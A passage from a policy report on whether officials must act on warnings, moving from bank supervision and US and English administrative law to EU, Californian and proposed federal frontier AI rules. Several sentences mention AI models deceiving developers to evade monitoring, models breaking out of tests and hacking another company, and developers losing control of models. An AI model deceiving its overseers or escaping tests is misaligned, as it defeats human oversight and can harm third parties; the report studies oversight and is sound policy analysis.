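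The count also left out the interest-rate problem for years, because examiners noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no finding until November 2022. If 20 findings obliged examiners to start enforcement, reluctant examiners could hold back the twentieth or combine three into one. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they already felt pressure to gather more evidence before criticising a bank. The published reviews also don't list the other banks that had more than 20 findings and did not fail, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

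The age of a serious finding would have been a better trigger than the total. Suppose supervisors had to escalate any urgent finding on liquidity, capital or interest-rate risk still open after six months, or publish their reasons for waiting. They would have had to decide what to do about the two urgent liquidity findings of 2 November 2021 by 2 May 2022, ten months before the run. The FDIC adopted a milder version in August 2023. Its examiners must consider enforcement if a bank has not corrected one of the more serious findings by the end of an examination cycle, and must justify in writing any recommendation not to escalate. GAO found that this rule would have made examiners consider escalating Signature's liquidity problems as early as 2019, but that it was unclear whether they would have escalated them. The Federal Reserve has suggested giving more attention to old and important findings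 but has not set a deadline for acting on them.

Supervisors can get around an age limit by closing a finding early or opening a new one under another name. The limit also would not have applied to SVB's interest-rate risk until somebody wrote a finding about it. SVB might have failed anyway. Interest rates were already rising by May 2022, and selling the securities would have meant taking a loss, though probably a smaller one than the bank faced in March 2023. With ten months, supervisors could at least have pressed the bank to raise capital and arrange emergency borrowing before its depositors panicked.

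## What happens when an official ignores or evades the duty?

The Federal Reserve's staff broke no law by leaving their agreement with Silicon Valley Bank in draft for months, because only an internal procedure required them to act. An official who misses a statutory deadline breaks the law, and someone harmed by the delay can often ask a court to order a response. But an official may be able to avoid the duty lawfully if the statute lets that official decide whether the event that triggers it has happened.

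### How American courts treat silence

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how US federal agencies make decisions, requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case on this power is the US Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An environmental group had sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting people drive off-road vehicles across land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. By statute, the government "shall continue to manage" such land so that it remains suitable for that protection.

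The justices agreed that this duty was mandatory but unanimously held that the group could not enforce it this way. A court can compel only a discrete act that the law requires, such as issuing a rule, an order or a licence. A judge who ordered an agency to meet a broad goal would also have to decide whether the agency had met it, and would end up supervising its daily work.

A duty to "give proper attention to safety warnings" would probably fail this test, but a duty to "publish a decision on each warning within 60 days" would probably pass, because a judge can check whether the decision exists.

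The Supreme Court also distinguished failing to act from denying a request. Courts can usually examine an agency's reasons for a denial, but an agency that stays silent gives none. An official may therefore be safer in court after ignoring a warning than after rejecting it for poor reasons. A statute can remove this advantage by treating silence as a refusal, as the law on chemical petitions does.

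When the law requires an act but sets no date, judges decide whether the delay is unreasonable. They use six considerations, known as the TRAC factors, from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 appeals court case about slow decisions on telephone charges:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable set by Congress, or another sign of the speed it expected, can show what is reasonable.
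- Delay is harder to excuse when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court should consider how an order would affect the agency's other priorities.
- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- It need not find that the agency acted in bad faith.

The factors have no fixed weights, so the results are hard to predict. In 1991 the same appeals court refused to help Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had missed a 180-day statutory deadline. Moving Barr's applications up the queue would only have moved other companies' applications back. That reasoning makes sense for similar applications, but less sense for safety warnings, since one warning may be far more urgent than the rest.

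### What a judge can order

A judge can order an official to make a decision by a set date, but can rarely control what the official decides. The Supreme Court cited as an example a 1996 law that gave the communications regulator six months to write certain rules. If the regulator had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue the rules promptly, but would have had "no power to specify what the action must be".

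For example, in September 2007 two environmental groups petitioned EPA to ban the insecticide chlorpyrifos on food crops because of evidence that it harms children's brain development. Nearly eight years later EPA had still not given a final answer, so an appeals court ordered one by 31 October 2015. EPA proposed a ban and obtained more time to finish it. In March 2017, two days before the extended deadline, the agency's new leaders denied the petition.

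The order led EPA to answer the groups, but the agency refused their request instead of doing what it had proposed. The groups challenged the refusal, and in 2021 the court ordered EPA to end or modify the permitted uses. EPA ended them all, but in 2023 a different appeals court cancelled that decision at the request of farm groups.

If a statute requires only a review, a court can enforce only the review. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to review its rules on sewage sludge, which farmers spread as fertiliser, every two years. Farmers and ranchers in Texas sued because EPA had not regulated PFAS, or "forever chemicals", in sludge. According to ELR's summary, *Farmer v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the court ruled that EPA has an enforceable duty to conduct these reviews, but no duty to identify and regulate pollutants on the same timetable. The law firm MG+M's *Federal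 Court Dismisses Lawsuit Against EPA Over Regulation of PFAS* reports that EPA has issued nine reviews since 2005 but has identified no new pollutants since 1993, apart from noting that PFAS are present in sludge.

The farmers have appealed. A business group has urged the appeals court, in a brief described on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Farmer v. EPA* (2026) page, to hold that a duty to review rules creates no duty to regulate. A legislature that wants more than a review should therefore require it explicitly, for example by ordering the official to "determine within 60 days whether the dam is safe" and listing the questions the official must answer in the determination. A judge still could not dictate the official's conclusion but could send back a determination that skipped a listed question.

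An official might also ignore the court. In *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), Nicholas Parrillo studied federal agencies' disobedience of court orders. He found that trial judges were willing to hold agencies in contempt, but higher courts almost always blocked fines or imprisonment. Contempt findings still had some effect because they shamed officials and their lawyers.

### The position in England

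English courts can likewise order a minister to perform a duty, and they can intervene when a minister uses a discretionary power to defeat the purpose of an Act. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers complained about milk prices and the minister refused to send their complaint to an investigating committee. The House of Lords, then the highest court, made him reconsider. He sent the complaint to the committee, which sided with the farmers, but he declined to follow its report.

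English judges can do more when the law sets a standard for the result. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ordered ministers to produce new air pollution plans by the end of the year. The ministers met the deadline, but the High Court found the main plan unlawful in 2016 and its replacement partly unlawful in 2018. It could do so because the rules required the plans to end the breach of pollution limits as soon as possible.

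### The greenhouse gas finding

Section 202 of the US Clean Air Act requires the head of the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" contributes to pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. Lawyers call this judgment an endangerment finding. The duty to set standards begins only once the official makes the finding, and the section gives no deadline for making it.

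In October 1999 a group of environmental organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. EPA refused in September 2003, saying that the Clean Air Act did not cover these gases and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did. Massachusetts and others sued, and in April 2007 they won 5–4 in the Supreme Court. The Court had "little trouble concluding" that EPA could regulate the gases if it formed the necessary judgment (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?*, 2026). EPA could find a danger, find none, or explain in terms of the statute why it could not decide, but the Court set no deadline for doing so.

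EPA staff drafted a finding that greenhouse gases were dangerous, and in December 2007 an EPA official e-mailed it to the White House office that reviews new regulations. The New York Times reported in June 2008 that officials there knew what the message contained and did not open it. That month an appeals court refused to order EPA to decide, and in July the agency published a request for public comment instead of a finding.

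EPA made the finding in December 2009, under a new president. Ten years had passed since the petition and 32 months since the Supreme Court's ruling. Standards for cars followed, and then rules for other sources. When EPA regulated new power plants in 2015, it said that it did not need to make a new endangerment finding, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?*

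EPA announced on 12 February 2026 that it was repealing the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and the repeal took effect on 20 April (National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks*, 2026). It relied mainly on legal arguments rather than challenging the science (Nilsen's *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, 2026). EPA now reads section 202 as giving it no authority to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change.

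The law professor writing for The Volokh Conspiracy sympathizes with that reading and once drafted a brief defending it, but calls EPA's arguments "weak and unpersuasive" because the Supreme Court rejected the same reading in 2007. EPA may be hoping that the Court will now decide differently. Three of the four dissenters from 2007 are still on the Court, but none of the five justices in the majority is.

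The courts have moved slowly. According to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), 17 health and environmental organisations sued over the repeal, and 16 groups, many of them the same, later asked EPA to reconsider. A coalition including 24 states filed its own suit in March. The challengers caused some of the delay by asking the court to postpone the main written arguments while EPA considered their request. As of mid-August, the court had not scheduled those arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on a blog that opposes climate regulation.

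A group of young people asked the court to suspend the repeal while the lawsuit continued. They argued that less efficient cars sold in that time could emit an extra 942 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (Guillén, 2026, *Youth seek to block EPA repeal of climate endangerment finding*). The judges refused on 5 October 2026 (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), so the repeal remains in force. An Earthjustice lawyer told Nilsen in February that the case would take a few years.

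A deadline would have shortened the delay. If EPA had been required to answer the 1999 petition within 90 days, as it is for petitions about chemicals, its answer would have been due in January 2000. EPA's lawyers had concluded in 1998 that the Clean Air Act covered carbon dioxide, so the agency might have granted the petition.

But a deadline would not have prevented a later reversal. Congress could have made one harder by naming greenhouse gases in the Act, which would have removed the legal argument behind the repeal. It could also have had a panel of scientists make the finding, or allowed EPA to withdraw it only on new evidence. These rules would also make a mistaken finding harder to correct, so they suit hazards for which the evidence is already strong.

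### Refusing to say that the trigger has fired

An official can sometimes avoid a duty by not deciding whether the conditions for it exist. American spending laws have long barred most aid to a government after a military coup deposes the country's elected leader. On 3 July 2013, Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, whom voters had elected a year earlier. Egypt was then receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid.

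Later that month the Obama administration said the law did not require it to determine whether a coup had taken place, and that it would not do so. It considered the aid important to regional security and to its influence over the new government. In October it held back some aircraft, tanks and missiles as a matter of policy, then released them in 2015. The cut-off was meant to be automatic, but it never applied because it depended on a determination that no official was required to make.

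Congress could have closed this gap by requiring officials to make a determination within 30 days, in this case by 2 August 2013, and suspending the aid if they missed the deadline. A lawsuit would have been a poor substitute, since American judges are reluctant to decide questions of foreign policy and few people could show that the aid had harmed them personally.

A court may find that an official's duty never arose, even if the official has not publicly refused to act. In May 2026 an appeals court dismissed a suit by two environmental groups over PFAS from plastic containers. The opinion, as quoted in *DC Circuit dismisses case for fast-tracked PFAS review* (Borst, 2026), refers to doubt that EPA had to bring an enforcement action at all, and to a finding that any such duty "had not been triggered". A duty triggered by a measured limit would leave less room for this kind of dispute.

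### When the law acts by default

A law can remove the benefit of staying silent by setting an outcome that takes effect if the official does not act. Congress did this in 1984 because it had lost patience with EPA over hazardous waste. A 1976 law had given the agency until April 1978 to write its main rules, but EPA did not issue most of them until May 1980, after a lawsuit. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 set a series of dates on which restrictions on burying untreated waste would take effect unless EPA had set standards for treating it.

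| Waste | Deadline | Default if EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban on land disposal | Published rules the day before |
| Liquids containing certain metals, cyanides and other toxic substances | 8 July 1987 | Ban on land disposal | Published rules that day |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Disposal only at better-built sites, and only if no practical treatment existed | Issued rules that month, but left some wastes under the default |
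| Second third | 8 June 1989 | The same | Issued rules that month |
| Last third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban on land disposal | Issued rules that month |

EPA did much better here than with its previous rules, which were two years late. The default also gave companies a reason to want EPA to finish. A chemical manufacturer would normally gain from a delay, but without a treatment standard it might now have nowhere to put its waste. Congress let EPA postpone a ban for up to two years if the country had too little treatment capacity, and EPA did so for some wastes.

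Rules issued on time could still be flawed. In 1992 an appeals court struck down parts of the last set, partly because they let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating the toxic substances in them.

Legislators can also misjudge how officials will respond to a threatened default. In 2011 Congress passed a law that would cut spending across the government if a committee of its members failed to agree on savings. Congress made the cuts crude so that both parties would want to avoid them. The committee failed anyway, and about $85 billion of cuts began in March 2013. The default should therefore be something the public can tolerate. For a suspect dam, partly lowering the reservoir would be better than emptying it.

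### What deadlines do to an agency's work

Most statutory deadlines have no automatic consequence if an agency misses them. A 1985 study by two American environmental institutes found that EPA had met only about 14% of the deadlines Congress set for it. Congress can take credit for a tight deadline when it passes a law, and the agency takes the blame later for missing it.

The best-known statistical study is *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell. It used the public lists in which federal agencies record the rules they are working on, and compared rules that had deadlines with rules that did not. It found that deadlines modestly sped up rulemaking, but also made agencies more likely to issue a rule without first asking the public for comments, which American law allows when there is good cause.

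Skipping comments can save months, but engineers, companies and residents lose a chance to point out mistakes. Gersen and O'Connell also argued that a deadline for one task can delay work that has no deadline. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the reasons for setting it. If Congress sets deadlines for the most urgent rules, agencies might have hurried to finish those rules anyway.

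Later research on new medicines looked more directly at the quality of decisions. Since 1992 the FDA has charged drug companies fees and, in return, has aimed to decide on most applications within fixed periods. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that approvals bunched shortly before these target dates. Drugs approved in the two months before a target date were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including problems that led to withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, but a larger study led by Carpenter in 2012 reached a similar conclusion.

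Difficult applications may take longer and also carry more risk, so the rush may not explain the whole difference. The deadlines also cut review times sharply and got useful drugs to patients sooner. Congress paired the deadlines with fees that paid for more reviewers.

These findings suggest that a response trigger should set a short deadline for a simple decision, such as whether a warning needs a full review, and a longer one for the review itself. An official who needs more time could extend the review deadline once by publishing the reason. Without any extension, a reviewer who runs out of time may declare that there is no danger because that takes less work than proving there is one.

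### The case for leaving officials free to choose

The main argument for discretion is that an agency can't pursue every danger at once, and usually knows better than a legislature or a court which dangers are worst. The US Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a use it had not approved. The Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, because that decision involves weighing the agency's resources and chances of success.

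A law that makes an office inspect dams that have drawn warnings reduces danger only when the warnings are a better guide than the engineers' own choices. Suppose an office can inspect 100 dams a year, and its engineers find a serious fault in one of every ten they choose. A new law makes the office spend 40 of those inspections on dams that have drawn warnings. If one in 20 of those dams has a serious fault, the office finds eight faults a year instead of ten. If one in five does, it finds 14. The loss in the first case would probably be smaller than these figures suggest, because the office would drop its least promising inspections first.

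However, the research on endangered species petitions suggested that officials do not always choose the best priorities. Elected legislators also set priorities when they impose a deadline. If they have chosen badly, officials can ask them to change the law or provide more staff, which is better than quietly missing the deadline.

Supporters of discretion also argue that, because voters elect governments to change policy, a new president should be able to revisit an endangerment finding made under the previous one. This is a good argument against letting one administration bind all later ones, but it doesn't justify leaving an e-mail unopened. An official with a duty to decide can still decide against action, and the public can then see the decision and challenge the reasons for it.

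A modest duty would preserve most of the official's freedom. The statute could let the official postpone a review by publishing a short statement naming the more urgent work. Writing the statement might take an afternoon, and over several years readers could see whether the official kept postponing review of the same warning.

Diplomacy is a harder case because a public statement can do damage. Calling Egypt's change of government a coup might have weakened American influence there, whether or not the aid continued. In its spending law for 2023, Congress later gave the Secretary of State the power to waive the restriction for particular programmes on grounds of national security. A government that wants to keep sending aid can now admit that a coup has taken place and explain why the aid should continue.

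## What must officials do with a warning under frontier AI laws and bills?

Frontier AI laws set many deadlines, mostly for the companies and experts who send warnings rather than the officials who receive them. None of the European Union's AI Act, California's law and the main US federal bill requires an official to decide by a fixed date what to do about a warning that a frontier model is dangerous.

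### Qualified alerts in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who, among other tasks, watch for dangers from general-purpose AI models. Under *Article 90*, the panel "may" send a qualified alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which bring extra duties for the developer. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company.

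Once an alert arrives, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. It can demand documents, test the model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. But it doesn't have to use any of these powers, decide by a deadline, or tell the panel what it has decided. The AI Office must inform the board of any measures it takes, but need not tell the board anything if it takes none.

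One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes the alerts in stronger terms. In the European Commission's *Recital 163*, they "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles but do not let them override clear ones, and the article's "may" is fairly clear. The recital is therefore better evidence of what legislators expected than of what the law requires. The Commission could meet that expectation without changing the law by promising to investigate every alert.

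A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert before it can be sent, according to the implementing rules reproduced in *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* by Springflod, a Swedish consultancy. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes, and an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The European Systemic Risk Board, by comparison, can issue a warning with a majority of the members present. The AI Office must provide a secure channel for sending, correcting, withdrawing and closing alerts. Article 18 doesn't specify who may close an alert or require them to give a reason.

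The European Commission appointed the experts for renewable terms of 24 months, and most of them work in universities. On 9 October 2026 they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission's account of the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert. The panel may have sent one without the public knowing, because neither Article 90 nor Article 18 requires anyone to publish an alert, and the experts have signed declarations of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the panel was reassured, failed to agree, or sent an alert that the Commission set aside.

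There is a reasonable case for leaving the Commission some choice, since its staff may already be investigating the model or may know something the panel doesn't. But 31 experts from many countries are unlikely to agree on a frivolous alert, so alerts should be rare, and answering each one in writing would take the Commission very little work.

The same Act sets a deadline for officials to respond to reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, but it sets no such deadline for the most capable models. Under Article 73, once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a company's report. When employees report violations of the Act to a national authority, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires the authority to acknowledge the report within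 seven days and generally to give feedback within three months.

### What California's office must do

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is firmer in that it requires the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to review developers' incident reports, though it does not require review of reports from the public. Developers and the public can both submit reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

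However, the office only has to review the report, not investigate the danger it describes. An official can comply by reading the report and filing it, without questioning the engineers, testing the model or recording a conclusion. The law also sets no deadline for the review. If a developer discovers on 1 March that one of its models has deceived the staff who monitor it, the company must report this by 16 March, but the office could read the report that afternoon or in December and still comply.

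Much depends on which incidents companies have to report. The law's definition, in AGORA's copy, has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

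A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Deception can count even when nobody is hurt, so CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) is slightly too strict in describing this as a high bar that excludes incidents without deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. But a model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company, as several did in 2026, may well fall outside all four parts.

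Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, usually every three months. These summaries may be the earliest warnings the state receives, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The office must keep the summaries secure, but it doesn't have to read them, because its duty to review covers only incident reports.

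The office or the state's Attorney General "may" pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to. When deciding, they must strongly consider trade secrets, security and public safety. Members of the public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. The yearly summary for legislators covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, so if staff fall behind, it will leave out the reports they haven't read.

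The office could lose its main source of warnings. It may designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's reporting requirement, and a developer that chooses to comply with that rule need not also report to the state. The federal rule must be at least roughly as strict, but it doesn't have to require reports to California. This would spare companies from reporting twice, but it would also end the state's duty to review those incidents, because that duty begins only when the state receives a report.

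### Employees who warn

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning people whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

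The company owes an employee who raises a warning more of a response than the state does. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. It must also share these disclosures every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. An employee who takes the same warning to the Attorney General has no right to an acknowledgement, an investigation or a reply, and the Attorney General's yearly report on such disclosures contains only anonymised totals.

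An engineer with a serious concern would therefore benefit from using both routes. The internal channel produces a dated series of answers, which she could later show to an investigator. But her employer would be judging its own conduct, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the Special Counsel to review the employer's findings.

### New York, Illinois and the case for transparency

Other states have copied much of California's approach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and report every year. Illinois has enacted Senate Bill 315, which likewise covers incident reports and safety frameworks, the plans developers publish for managing catastrophic risks.

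The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but it has less force against a duty to respond, since a deadline for reading and answering a letter doesn't become obsolete when a new model appears. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models, centred on safety frameworks that developers write and publish. Officials can learn from a published framework what a company has promised, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the company or an employee reports that the promise hasn't been kept.

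*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims. The report lists triage of incident information as one of the design choices California makes in implementing the law. That suggests the Office of Emergency Services could set its own deadline for reading reports without waiting for the legislature. One co-author has since joined the office, so the advice should reach it.

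According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other organisations' security. This change might well produce more warnings, but it would not require officials to do more with them.

In November 2026 California's government published recommendations for a stronger law, including a power for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also require developers to report a critical safety incident to the office within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former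 employees.

The clearest new duty for officials would begin after each shutdown order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the Office of Emergency Services would then have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. This duty would not apply if officials received a warning and decided against a shutdown, although they might learn more from a warning they wrongly rejected. The recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them.

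### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in July 2026, would create a national reporting system under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had happened, so they could not wait until they had finished their own investigations. The bill defines such incidents more broadly than California does, because it would count losing control of a model even if nobody were hurt.

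The Under Secretary "shall review" every report from a developer. This appears to include the regular summaries of risks from internal use, which California's office does not have to review. Reviewing reports from the public is again optional. The bill sets no deadline for the review and requires no finding or reply. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a yearly anonymised summary that, like California's, covers only reviewed incidents.

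After an incident, the Under Secretary "may" order an extra assessment of one of the largest developers. State attorneys general could also ask to receive the incident reports, and could sue a developer that broke the reporting rules for up to $1 million a day. This would add a useful second check, but the attorneys general couldn't make the Under Secretary review anything.

The bill has no whistleblower section, so an employee who knew of a danger inside a company would have the same standing as anyone else. The employee could report it through the confidential channel for members of the public, but the Under Secretary could ignore the report, and the bill would not protect the employee from dismissal.

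State law might not fill the gap for long. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt laws states have already passed.

### When an outside assessor finds an imminent danger

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed outside assessor. This would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report on the company's safety at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned an earlier finding. The bill sets specific time limits for most of the steps.

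| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | IVO | 7 days |
| Answer the recommendations in a regular report | Developer | 14 days |
| Judge whether that answer is adequate | IVO | 7 days |
| Refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | IVO | 72 hours |
| Rule on whether a redaction in a published report is justified | Under Secretary | 30 days |
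| Decide what to do about a referral | Secretary | No limit |

The bill would give the Under Secretary a month to resolve a dispute over redactions, but it sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a possible catastrophe. The IVO refers the matter "for consideration of an emergency order", and the Secretary "may issue" an order suspending or restricting the model. Nothing in the bill requires the Secretary to reach a decision, reply to the IVO or give reasons for not acting.

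Deadlines do apply once the Secretary acts. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule by 10 April. The provisional order expires no later than 15 April, so a ruling on 10 April leaves five days to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can apply at any point to have the order lifted, and must get an answer within 14 days.

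These limits protect a company from an open-ended suspension based on a hunch, and Congress has good reason to want them. But together they make acting much more work than waiting. A Secretary who issues an order must send it to congressional committees within three days and defend it at a hearing and perhaps in court, none of which is required to set a referral aside. An official who worries more about a false alarm than about missing a real danger will find it easier to set the referral aside.

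Congress might not find out about a rejected referral. The Secretary would report to the committees at least twice a year on orders, hearings and lawsuits, but the bill doesn't mention referrals that led to no action. State attorneys general who had opted in would receive copies of the referrals and could complain publicly, within the limits of confidentiality. A court could do little for them, because the word "may" creates no duty for it to enforce.

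Another clause would make Section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent several agencies from giving a developer conflicting orders. But if the Secretary was wrong to wait, no other federal official could use another law to restrict the model on that ground. The Under Secretary, who would probably understand the technical evidence better than the Secretary, could only advise.

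The procedure for nuclear weapons sites is stronger here because the President must make a decision on each warning of an imminent threat, though it also sets no deadline for doing so.

In practice, a Secretary would probably take a referral from a licensed expert seriously, and would be more likely to act too slowly than to refuse to act. Lawyers might ask for better evidence, the developer might promise a repair, and the model could stay in use for weeks without anyone deciding that it should.

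### Would assessors send the warning?

The FRONTIER Act relies on IVOs to raise concerns about companies that pay them. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own.

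Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and seen the developer fail to carry it out. This encourages IVOs to put their concerns in writing early. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable concern, which would leave the Under Secretary with long reports and little sense of which concerns matter.

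An emergency referral is a bigger step for an IVO. The bill would protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes they failed to prevent. This protection covers losses caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, so it does not seem to cover a developer's claim for business lost through a mistaken referral. An assessor who was 60% sure of a danger might therefore hesitate to make a referral, even though a 60% chance of catastrophe is ample reason to warn someone.

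### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce, the same period as in the FRONTIER Act. To block a model, the department would then have to petition a federal court and prove its case. No other agency could suspend the model. Stanciuc doesn't mention any deadline for the department to decide whether to go to court.

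Requiring a judge's approval could help prevent a Secretary from misusing an emergency power against a company that had annoyed the President, but the model would keep running until the judge approved the suspension. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order a suspension first and defend it afterwards, which suits a danger that may arrive within days. The proposed Californian power would also take effect immediately, with judicial review to follow.

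Critics focused on this difference and on the evaluators. Shakeel Hashim wrote in the newsletter Transformer that the draft makes a model much harder to block and sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the 72-hour duty would produce few warnings, because a company could choose an evaluator unlikely to find an imminent risk.

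In Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's main ideas, saying it would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". By 20 October the company had also promised to rewrite the section on which state laws the bill would override, calling its wording "not precise enough". That change could affect state reporting laws such as California's, but it would not settle what the Department of Commerce must do when it receives a report.

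### A ten-year review, and Britain's lack of a statute

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires a federal review of catastrophic risks, including those from AI, on a fixed schedule rather than in response to warnings. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency had to assess these risks and report to Congress within a year, and must do so again every ten years. RAND, a policy institute, published an assessment for the department in October 2024 that covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

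The reports are due every ten years, which may be adequate for asteroids. The next is due around the end of 2033, and the department would not have to bring it forward in response to a warning about AI, however serious or often repeated.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests new models by agreement with their developers. If its staff find a danger, they can tell the company and ministers, but no frontier AI law requires either to respond. Ministers would, however, have a duty to answer a coroner who wrote to them after an AI system had contributed to a death.

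### Duties by law

This table sets out what officials must do under the EU, Californian, US federal and British arrangements.

| Law or bill | Warning | What officials must do | Deadline for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Qualified alert from the scientific panel | Nothing; the Commission "may" use its powers | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developer's incident report, within 15 days | Review the report | None |
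| California, SB 53 | Incident report from the public | Nothing; the office "may" review it | None |
| California, SB 53 | Developer's summary of risks from internal use | Keep it secure | None |
| California, SB 53 | Employee's disclosure to the Attorney General | Count it, if reviewed, in an anonymised report | Yearly from 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer's incident report, within 72 hours | Review the report | None |
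| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Incident report from the public | Nothing; the Under Secretary "may" review it | None |
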